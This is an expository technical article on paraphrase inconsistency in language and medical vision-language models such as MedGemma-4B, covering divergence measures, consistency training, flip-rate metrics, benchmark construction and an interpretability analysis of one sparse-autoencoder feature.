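# Consistency under paraphrase in language and vision-language models: training on answer distributions and on final answers

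## Reworded questions, answer distributions and final answers

Language models and vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can answer the same question differently when someone rewords it. Researchers call this paraphrase sensitivity, or inconsistency, and several groups have tried to remove it through training. Their methods either train the model to keep the probability of each possible answer the same across wordings or train on the model's final answer.

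Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, put two questions about the same chest X-ray to MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model from Google with about four billion weights. The model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?", though both questions are about pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A change of answer between two paraphrases about the same input is called a flip.

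The size of the change shows up in the margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". A positive margin means yes and a negative one means no. The first question had a margin of 8.75 and the second a margin of −0.625. A margin m converts to a probability by

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

which gives 99.98% for the first wording and 34.9% for the second. (These are shares of the probability that falls on the two words "yes" and "no"; the margin ignores everything else the model might have said.) So the model went from near-certainty to a mild no. The case is an extreme one, which the researchers picked from a collection of known flips. Across their test set of 158 yes/no questions the margins of paired wordings differed by 1.63 on average, against 9.375 here.

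### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. In MedGemma-4B, a vision encoder turns the X-ray into 256 image tokens, one for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid, and places them before the question's tokens (Sadanandan and Behzadan, *PSF-Med*, 2026). The image tokens were therefore identical for the two pleural questions, and only the text after them differed.

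Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic that follows. The network compresses the whole sequence into a single vector. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the inner product of the two is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u), with the sum running over all tokens u

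Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the margin is also the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Changing a few words in the question changes the summary vector and therefore every logit.

Only a few tokens count as answers. For the X-ray questions, these are "Yes" and "No", and the softmax over their two logits gives the answer distribution. Older visual question answering models, such as those Kant, Moudgil and colleagues describe in *Contrast and Classify* (2020), had this restriction built in because they ended in a classifier over a fixed list of answers.

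Greedy choice takes the most probable answer from the distribution, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Under sampling, the second pleural question would get a yes about 35 times in 100. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and that low values sharpen the distribution. A temperature of 0.3 reduces the 35 to about 11, but temperature never changes which answer is most probable.

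Sampling complicates any test of consistency, because a model can give different answers even when the wording stays the same. If the second pleural question were put to the model twice in identical words, the two sampled answers would disagree 45% of the time. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used deterministic decoding throughout *Same Question, Different Answers*, so that a changed answer had to come from the changed wording. Answer probabilities are also harder to measure when a model writes out its reasoning. The answer is then whatever a reader or program extracts from the finished text, and its probability is a sum over every text that would have ended in that answer. Researchers can only estimate this sum by sampling.

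### How far apart two answer distributions are

Write p for the answer distribution under the first pleural question (yes 0.9998, no 0.0002) and q for the one under the second (yes 0.349, no 0.651). Total variation is the easiest distance to read:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| = 0.65

About 65% of the probability would have to move from one answer to the other to turn p into q.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

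KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)] = 1.05

With natural logarithms, the reverse direction KL(q‖p) is 5.05. The two numbers differ because each direction averages over a different distribution. Under q, "no" is the more likely answer, but p gave it a probability close to zero, so the log ratio for that answer is large. If p had given "no" zero probability, KL(q‖p) would be infinite, as the definition in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) makes explicit.

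Neither wording of a question has a better claim than the other to be the reference, so most consistency work uses a symmetric form:

½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] = 3.05

Some papers leave out the ½ and would report 6.10 for the same pair. With only two possible answers, symmetric KL equals half the total variation times the gap between the margins (½ × 0.651 × 9.375 = 3.05). Symmetric KL can therefore be well above zero for two wordings that produce the same final answer.

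The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average r, here 0.674 for yes and 0.326 for no:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r) = 0.31

Jensen–Shannon divergence is also symmetric, and it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, even when the two answer distributions confidently contradict each other. These measures are also used in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2023), for example, tries KL in both directions, Jensen–Shannon and total variation. In distillation the target is the teacher's distribution, but neither of two paraphrases is a teacher for the other, and the distance between their answer distributions doesn't determine which one should change.

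### What counts as a paraphrase

A paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In PSF-Med, a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan count two yes/no questions as paraphrases only if they would have the same answer for every possible chest X-ray. By this test, "Is there any sign of a pneumothorax?" is a paraphrase of "Is there a pneumothorax?", but "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" is not, because a model that finds a pneumothorax should answer yes to the original question and no to this one. Scoring that difference as a flip would penalise sound reasoning. Rewordings that change the scope of a question also fail the test. If the only effusion is on the right, the answer to "Is there an effusion?" is yes, but the answer to "Is there an effusion on the left?" is no.

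Applying the test to tens of thousands of pairs requires a language model as judge, and different models sometimes disagree. When a second model from another company checked 500 of the verdicts in PSF-Med, it agreed with 458. Some medical synonyms are also imprecise. The benchmark's examples pair "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) with "collapsed lung", and "atelectasis" (loss of air from the lung tissue itself) with "lung collapse". The two conditions are different but have nearly the same lay name, so some recorded flips may be reasonable responses to an imprecise synonym. Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases automatically in two ways, using a judge model and testing whether each question entails the other. People then read about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with the result 92% to 98% of the time.

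Consistency tests can also use looser paraphrases. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) use what they call quasi-paraphrases, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", which a model has to complete with the same network. They excluded relations with several right answers from their consistency score. For example, Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece, so a model that names one and then the other has not contradicted itself.

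Prompts with an added hint differ from reworded questions because they add content. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) pairs a plain request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 with a version in which the user believes it is 14 and asks for confirmation. The correct answer is 7 in both cases, so the second prompt tests whether the model gives in to the user's mistaken belief. Another pair adds to a question about emergency savings that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, and good advice might depend on that.

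### Why training compares distributions

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example yields a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, and gradient descent adjusts every trainable weight slightly to lower it. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The two pleural questions have cross-entropies of 0.0002 and 1.05 if the X-ray shows an effusion, and 8.75 and 0.43 if it does not.

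Many consistency experiments train only a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a small set of added weights, arranged as products of narrow matrices. Sadanandan and Behzadan added 4.38 million weights to MedGemma-4B, about 0.1% of the model's size, and left the vision encoder unchanged.

Elazar and colleagues first consider penalising a model whenever its top answers to two wordings differ, since the top answer is what users receive, but they abandon this loss because comparing two top answers is "discrete and discontinuous". In the pleural pair, suppose the loss is 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they agree. If training improves the second margin from −0.625 to −0.5, the loss is still 1. It stays at 1 for every margin below zero and then drops abruptly, so the gradient below zero is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow.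 *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022) describes the same problem in a choice between two options, where the gradient is zero throughout a region of predictions that lead to the wrong choice.

The usual solution is to replace the hard choice with a probability distribution over the choices, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) does for many kinds of discrete operations. To make the two answer distributions identical, Elazar and colleagues penalised the KL divergence between them in both directions. For the pleural pair, the same change from −0.625 to −0.5 lowers the symmetric KL from 3.05 to 2.88, so gradient descent has a usable gradient.

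The distribution-level objective requires more than the original goal of getting the same answer to every wording of a question. Identical distributions guarantee identical greedy answers, but the loss also penalizes differences in confidence when the answers already agree. For example, two wordings with margins of 8.75 and 2 both get a firm yes, yet the loss is still 0.40. A small remaining distance between the distributions also doesn't rule out a flipped answer if the margins are close to zero.

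A model's final answer can switch abruptly as its probabilities change, so objectives that train on final answers cannot rely on a gradient through that choice. Cross-entropy fixes one answer as the target and raises its probability, which changes smoothly, under every wording. The target can be the correct answer or, when nobody has supplied one, a consensus label, the answer that most wordings produce. Reinforcement learning can reward agreement without a gradient through the choice of answer. It samples answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

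Training on answer distributions and training on final answers are almost the same task when the model is nearly certain of its first answer. In the pleural case, KL(p‖q) and the cross-entropy of the second question on the label "yes" are both 1.05, because the first distribution puts nearly all its probability on "yes". The two methods differ when the model is unsure, because a label discards the uncertainty in the distribution.

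### Consistency, trust and correctness

If two clinicians ask a model the same question in different words and get opposite answers, they know one answer is wrong even before a radiologist looks at the image. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this reasoning to test models whose individual judgements people cannot check, because the model is better than they are or because the truth is not yet known. Leela Chess Zero, for example, plays far above human level, yet rotating or mirroring a position, which should make no difference, sometimes changed its estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. Even a beginner can see that at least one of those estimates must be badly off. Consistency checks are therefore a tool for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models when correct answers are hard or impossible to obtain.

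Average accuracy can hide inconsistency under paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found that paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions varied much more. For one small model on a set of factual questions, the answers to the original wording and the majority answers across wordings were equally accurate, although the two disagreed on 23% of the questions, because the gains and losses cancelled out. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones were more consistent, so the figures probably overstate the problem in the best current systems. A model that gets the original question right and a paraphrase wrong may well have learned the fact but fail to produce it reliably, which is how *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such cases.

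Matching answers can all be wrong, although contradictory answers prove that at least one is. Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for its type. It is 100% consistent and 23% accurate, while the most consistent real model in their comparison reached 61% consistency and 48% accuracy. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, especially for a weak model.

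When Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on the symmetric KL alone, the model collapsed to answering "Yes" to every question about every image. The margins of paired wordings became almost identical, but accuracy fell to chance. They prevented this collapse by adding cross-entropy on the correct answers to the loss.

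## How consistency under rewording is measured

The MedGemma-4B that collapsed to answering "Yes" every time had a perfect flip rate of zero because its answer never changed. Flip rates can also be misleading for models that work properly. Researchers must first write paraphrases, check that they preserve the meaning and extract an answer from each output, and any of these steps can create or hide flips. Across their papers, Sadanandan and Behzadan report flip rates of 6.7%, 14.6%, 42.9% and 81.7% for the ordinary MedGemma-4B.

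### Writing paraphrases and checking them

PSF-Med has two versions, which differ mainly in how Sadanandan and Behzadan checked the paraphrases. In both, GPT-4 reworded each question several times by swapping synonyms, rearranging the sentence, changing its formality or adding words like "any" and "significant".

The February 2026 version had 19,748 questions and filtered paraphrases by similarity. A small model trained on clinical text turned each question into a vector, and a paraphrase was kept if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's exceeded 0.90. A pattern search also removed pairs in which only one question contained a phrase such as "rule out". The April 2026 revision added a stricter test, in which a language model judges whether each question entails the other. The revised benchmark has 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam,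 with 92,856 paraphrases. About 81% of the questions ask whether a finding is present.

The judge rejected 93.3% of the negation paraphrases, which switch between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding. These had produced by far the most flips. The rates below date from before the judge's check:

| Type of paraphrase | What changes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | how specific the wording is | 7.2% |
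| Lexical | synonyms, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly" | 7.7% |
| Syntactic | sentence structure | 8.3% |
| Scope | quantifiers, such as "any" | 10.4% |
| Negation | presence or absence framing | 39.4% |

Much of the 39.4% probably consists of correct answers to reversed questions, such as whether a pneumothorax can be ruled out. The similarity filter was poor at excluding these questions because negation paraphrases were only slightly further from their originals than synonym swaps were (mean distance 0.274 versus 0.237).

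In the revised figures, the number of negation paraphrases and their rejection rate can't both describe the same set. The benchmark still lists 16,714 negation paraphrases. If those were the 6.7% that passed, GPT-4 would have had to write about 250,000, or nine for every question.

The judge can also be wrong, since the second model disagreed with 8.4% of the verdicts it checked. The lowest flip rates in the revised benchmark are around 3%, so a modest number of bad paraphrases could account for much of the apparent inconsistency in the most consistent models.

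Generated paraphrases can also be too easy. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, asked crowdworkers to reword 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems and had language models reword the same ones. The workers saw the whole problem and could go well beyond synonyms. They could, for example, reword "The man got a discount" as "The man saved 10% with a coupon". RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was less consistent on the human paraphrases than on the automatic ones in three of the four problem sets. Benchmarks that rely on generated paraphrases may therefore understate how often rewording a question would change the answer real users get. But the human paraphrases also strayed further from the original meaning, which may explain some of the gap.

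Selecting questions for inconsistency causes a different problem. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions in three wordings, each with the options in eight orders. A question stayed in the benchmark only if the model got it right in all eight orders under one or two of the wordings but not under all three. Of 18,542 mathematical questions, 7,140 remained. This makes the test demanding, but it also selects paraphrases that accidentally changed the meaning, since those produce different answers too. It is also unfair to the model used for filtering, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of ten models on both halves of the benchmark.

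### Reading an answer from the output

To score PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan search each output for words such as "yes", "present" and "visible", or "no", "absent" and "not seen". They exclude hedges like "possibly" and outputs that point both ways, such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax". This excludes between 2.1% and 14.6% of outputs, depending on the model and the image collection. A model that answers "yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another has arguably changed its answer, but the flip rate does not count this.

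Excluding unreadable outputs can distort a result badly. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) includes a test on 717 claims that an edit had turned from true to false. The base model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of them. It was correct on 73.71% of those 175, which is 17.99% of all 717. The fine-tuned models in the same test had no unreadable outputs. Fine-tuning often teaches a model to keep to the answer format, so if unreadable outputs are excluded, the flip rates before and after consistency training may cover different questions.

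Rewording a query sometimes changes the form of an answer but not its content. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, gave five compact models 150 queries, each in its original form and in five variants. Even at temperature zero, models asked for a bare label or a single letter often replied to a variant in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and Liu and Meng count the other 78% as having left the answer space. A program that compares strings exactly would count a change from "B" to "The best choice is B" as a flip.

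The effect can depend on one wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a program could read the confidence that Mistral-7B stated on a sentiment task in 0.2% of responses under one paraphrase and in at least 94% under three other prompt variants. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal made many more responses readable.

One remedy is to reword only the question and keep the format instruction fixed. In their work on LoRA training, Sadanandan and Behzadan always tell the model to "respond with only Yes or No" and do not use the text it generates. They measure the margin between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the first position of the answer, so no question has to be excluded. The disadvantage is that every question gets a margin, even when the model would have written something else.

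Longer outputs don't come from a short list of allowed answers. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) studies models that translate mathematics into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In one case, a model correctly translated "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple" but not "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple". Yet in almost all of the 401 pairs where both translations compiled, the two were nearly identical. A score that covers only those pairs misses every case where rewording stopped the translation from compiling.

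### Separating wording from chance

When a model samples its answers, some of the changes have nothing to do with the wording. Suppose it answers yes with probability p under one wording and q under another. One sample from each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two samples from the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording and 2q(1 − q) for the other. Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between wordings gives

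p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If p and q are both 0.7, the sampled answers disagree 42% of the time, entirely by chance. For the two pleural questions, sampled answers would disagree 65% of the time, with 23 percentage points due to chance and 42 due to the wording.

A study that samples answers has to run each wording several times to distinguish the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. The PSF-Med experiments avoid this problem by using greedy decoding.

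### Counting flips

Take a question with four paraphrases. The model answers yes to the original and to three of the paraphrases, and no to the remaining one. Sadanandan and Behzadan define two flip rates, which give very different results here:

pair-level flip rate = (paraphrases whose answer differs from the original's) / (all paraphrases)

question-level flip rate = (questions with at least one such paraphrase) / (all questions)

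The pair-level rate for this question is 1/4, or 25%. The question-level rate is 100%, because one disagreement is enough.

A question-level flip rate goes up when a benchmark includes more paraphrases of each question. In the first version of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B flipped on 12.4% of the questions with three paraphrases, 15.1% of those with four and 18.2% of those with five. The pair-level rate was 4.8%. If each paraphrase had an independent 4.8% chance of causing a flip, the question-level rates would be 13.7%, 17.9% and 21.8%. The actual rates are lower because a question that flips under one paraphrase is more likely to flip under another. *Hallucination-R1* reports both the failure rate under a single paraphrase and the failure rate under any of five.

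These flip rates also depend on which wording counts as the original. If the original had been the odd one out in the example, all four paraphrases would have disagreed with it and the pair-level rate would have been 100%. Observed agreement avoids this by comparing every wording with every other. For a question with n wordings, of which n_j receive answer j,

observed agreement = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

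With four yes answers and one no, the score over all pairs is (4 × 3 + 0) / (5 × 4) = 60%, whichever wording gets the no. On 500 PSF-Med questions, this score ranked the models in the same order as the comparison with the original, so the choice between them may matter little for rankings, though it does affect the score itself.

Faghih and colleagues use two further measures. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across all wordings, which is 0% in the example. Their non-determinism rate is the share of questions whose wordings produce at least two different labels, which is 100% in the example. The same five answers can therefore be reported as 0%, 25%, 40% or 100% inconsistent, depending on the measure.

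High agreement means little if a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Its usual purpose is to measure agreement among human raters: Srikanth and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for the four people who judged whether their paraphrases were valid. For a model, the wordings take the place of the raters. If P is the average observed agreement and p_j is the share of all answers that are j, then

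κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = Σ p_j²

Suppose the average agreement is 90%. A model that says yes half the time has a chance agreement P_e of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.8. A model that says yes 95% of the time has P_e = 0.905 and a kappa of about −0.05, so its answers agree across wordings no more than chance would predict. If a model has collapsed completely and gives the same answer to every question, kappa is undefined (0/0). This is a useful sign of collapse, whereas the model's flip rate of zero would look like success.

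### Scores that use the correct answer

Other scores compare whether the answers are right instead of comparing the answers themselves. Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

PC = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [θ(1 − θ)]

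If yes is the correct answer in the example above, θ is 0.8 and PC is 0.68. (It exceeds the observed agreement of 0.60 because the formula allows a wording to pair with itself, which matters when there are only a few wordings.)

This score separates errors caused by wording from errors caused by difficulty. A model with 80% accuracy might get every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest, which gives a PC of 1. Or it might get exactly four out of five wordings right on every problem, which gives a PC of 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy. The minimum for a model with accuracy A is 1 − 2A(1 − A), and the researchers use it to calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from wording. PC has to be read alongside accuracy, because the same PC means that wording causes a larger share of the variation when a model makes fewer errors. With a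 PC of 0.9, that share is 31% at 80% accuracy and 56% at 90% accuracy.

RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the comparison, had a PC of about 0.9. None of the other models, which ranged from simple word-count models to an early version of GPT-3, combined high accuracy with high consistency. These results are dated, but the formula is still useful.

Choi proposes a score called XParaCon. For each question, he computes the model's accuracy under each of the three wordings over the eight orders of the options. Then

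XParaCon = −log₂(average over questions of the standard deviation of the three accuracies)

Each extra point of XParaCon means the average standard deviation is half as large. Llama-3.1-8B scores 2.19 on general knowledge, an average deviation of 0.22. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 5.16 on mathematics, an average deviation of 0.03. XParaCon moves in finer steps than a flip rate, but it is still computed from final answers and does not measure the probabilities behind them. It also misses some inconsistency, since a model that gets half the option orders right under every wording has a standard deviation of zero even though its answers keep changing.

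Scores based on correctness count two different wrong answers as consistent. They can also be high for a model that rarely answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Faghih and colleagues label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Llama-3.1-8B's answers received conflicting labels on only 4.2% of the questions, compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1. But Llama was right about 1% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 38% of the time. In a test on part of the same set, Llama declined to answer 95% of the questions. The researchers therefore also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every wording, which it can't raise by refusing or by repeating a mistake.

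### Scores from probabilities

The mean margin difference is the average of |m(q) − m(q′)| over pairs of wordings, where m is the margin. The mean divergence is the average of the symmetric KL divergence, or another distance, between the two answer distributions. Unlike flip rates, both can detect changes in confidence when the answer stays the same.

Margin difference and symmetric KL can rank the same changes differently. If a margin goes from 8 to 12, the probability of yes rises from 99.97% to 99.999%, which makes no difference to anyone using the model. If it goes from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27% and the answer flips. The margin difference is 4 for the harmless change and only 2 for the harmful one, whereas symmetric KL is 0.0007 for the harmless change and 0.46 for the harmful one. A large mean margin difference may therefore come mostly from questions on which the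 model was certain anyway.

### One model, many flip rates

The first version of PSF-Med gives question-level flip rates for six medical models:

| Model | PadChest (Spain) | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 26.8% | 9.3% |
| CheXagent | 29.2% | 32.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| RadFM | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2% | 35.9% |

In the revised version, Sadanandan and Behzadan report that models change their answers under rewording at rates from 3% to 37%, across nine models and three image collections. The larger MedGemma changes its answers less often than the smaller one, and most models change theirs more often on the Spanish images. We can't tell how much of the drop from the earlier version is due to the judge's check, because the revised table also counts each paraphrase separately.

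Bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of these flips. If they did, accurate models should flip on the same questions, but the average correlation between two models' flips is only 0.07. Most flips seem to come from quirks of the individual model.

MedGemma-4B also appears in Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, which looks at whether consistent answers depend on the image. Its flip rates across the three papers are:

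| Flip rate | Paper | Questions | What counts as a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | *PSF-Med*, revised | benchmark after the judge's check | each paraphrase that changes the answer |
| 15.6% | *PSF-Med*, first version | 4,998 from MIMIC-CXR | any of three to five paraphrases |
| 14.6% | *Mechanistically Guided LoRA* | 158 from MIMIC-CXR, half with the answer yes | a change in the sign of the margin |
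| 42.9% | *Consistent but Dangerous* | 98 from MIMIC-CXR, about half with the answer yes | any of five paraphrases |
| 81.7% | *Consistent but Dangerous* | 861 from PadChest | any paraphrase |

Much of the difference between 6.7% and 15.6% comes from counting by question rather than by pair. The 14.6% figure is 23 flips in 158 questions, so given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 21%.

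The 42.9% is harder to explain. Having five paraphrases for every question isn't enough to explain it, since the first version of PSF-Med had a rate of only 18.2% for such questions. The five paraphrases include negation patterns, which the judge in PSF-Med nearly always rejected. If those patterns reverse the question, a model can be counted as flipping even when it answers every version correctly.

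The 81.7% reflects how the questions were chosen more than how the model behaves. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this set a "flip bank", a term they use elsewhere for a collection of known flips. On 250 other PadChest questions, half of which have the answer yes, they measured 13.6%. A flip bank is useful for studying flips but can't show how common they are.

In the LoRA paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a pair-level flip rate of 0.16% for PSF-Med, a thirtieth of the 4.8% in the benchmark's own paper. Differences in counting do not explain the gap.

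### Consistency and task performance

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) doubt that consistency needs separate attention. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, they argue that a model becomes consistent on a task once it has mastered it. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with 24 versions of every prompt, and counted a question as robust only if all 24 outputs agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews.

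Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right must usually give the same answer. The researchers therefore compare their results with a chance baseline, the accuracy raised to the power of 24. For IMDB, this baseline is between 33% and 54%, well below the actual scores. But it assumes that errors fall at random across the 24 versions of each question. Any model that is more accurate on some reviews than on others will score above it, whether or not the model is sensitive to wording.

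The experiment also provides less evidence about paraphrase than its title suggests. The 24 versions combine two prompt templates with different numbers of worked examples, random added characters and two sampling temperatures. Only the template is paraphrased, so the questions keep their wording. Some of the disagreement must also be sampling noise. The researchers find that each of these factors has little effect on average accuracy, but the results of Faghih and colleagues show that average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change.

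There are exceptions to the trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56% respectively. In an older benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalyse, Llama-3.1-8B was consistently wrong on a set of financial questions, with the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 63%. Lunardi and colleagues saw a similar pattern among small models.

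The general trend is still credible for capable models on tasks they do well. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model and found that the larger ones were more accurate and more consistent. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved both accuracy and consistency, but didn't eliminate inconsistency. High accuracy didn't eliminate it either. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but gave conflicting answers across wordings on 15% of them.

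Newer models are probably more consistent under rewording, but it is hard to tell from PSF-Med whether this is also true for medical images. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two newer general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only on the benchmark's 500 hardest questions, so the results aren't comparable with flip rates on the full set.

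## Where inside the model the answer changes

MedGemma-4B processes a question in 34 layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a list of 2,560 numbers, using the hidden states of earlier tokens. The answer comes from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Two paraphrases produce different hidden states from the first layer on because their words differ. If the model answers them differently, that difference must turn into a different answer at some depth. Researchers look for this point with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into parts, and with activation patching, which copies hidden states or parts of them from one run of the model into another.

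### Taking hidden states apart and swapping them

A single number in a hidden state rarely means anything on its own. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list as a combination of a few patterns from a much larger collection. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps for a hidden state x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step gives a long list f with one value for each pattern, or feature. The function σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The second step rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error and the number of active features. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan applied to MedGemma has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active at each token.

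McDougall and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models from Google, rather than on MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore checked how well the autoencoders fit MedGemma. The reconstructions captured 99.7% of the variance in its hidden states, on both medical and general prompts. Researchers still have to infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, because a good fit doesn't show this.

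Activation patching tests whether a hidden state, or part of one, affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on one wording and saves a hidden state. They then run it on the other wording, replace the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the second wording now gets the first wording's answer, copying that state was enough to change the answer. Researchers can test a single feature the same way by changing only its contribution to the hidden state.

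### A feature that changes with the wording

To study flips in MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 of them in a set called FlipBank, which doesn't overlap with their test set of 158 questions. Each case is a pair of questions about the same X-ray that have a cosine similarity above 0.95 but got clearly opposite answers from the model. The answer went from yes to no in 94 cases and from no to yes in 64. The pairs didn't have to pass the entailment check used in the revised PSF-Med, so some may differ in meaning.

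For each pair, the researchers took the last token's hidden state at layer 17, ran it through the autoencoder and compared the features. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In the pleural case, its activation rose from 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?" to 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?".

They then put 16 differently worded questions about pneumothorax to the model, all with the same X-ray:

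| Kind of question | Example | Mean value of Feature 3818 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?" | 344.5 | 302 to 386 |
| Similar length, different grammar | | 296.0 | 272 to 342 |
| Uncertainty | "Might there be pneumothorax?" | 169.5 | 0 to 282 |
| Exclusion | "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" | 0 | 0 |

In the LoRA paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about the presence of a finding from questions about its absence. Their main example doesn't fit this account. Both pleural questions ask about presence, so the feature's value should be around 300 for both, but it is 0 for the first. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the questions' different grammar may explain this.

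In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan describe feature 3818 as a detector of formal language. "Is cardiomegaly present?" scores 312 and "Big heart?" scores 23. This description fits the score for the second pleural question but not the first, whose wording is not casual. The two papers also report different scores for "Does this show X?", with 296 in the LoRA paper and between 0 and 50 in PSF-Med. In a set of control pairs in the LoRA paper, the formal "Is there evidence of mass?" scored 0 while "Can you see a tumor?" scored 140. Feature 3818 responds to something about the wording, but neither description accounts for all the measurements.

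The description of the feature matters when deciding whether to remove it. If the feature separates presence questions from exclusion questions, the model may need it to answer both correctly.

### What happens without the feature

To test whether the feature affects the answer, the researchers subtracted its change from the hidden state of the paraphrase:

x_patched = x_para − Δf · d

Here Δf is the change in the feature's value (268 in the pleural case) and d is its direction. The margin of the second pleural question rose from −0.625 to 2.0, which changed the answer from no to yes and recovered 28% of the gap between the two wordings (2.625 of 9.375 points). Ten random features recovered 8% on average. This is strangely high, because the researchers picked features that had barely changed in this case, so there should have been almost nothing to subtract.

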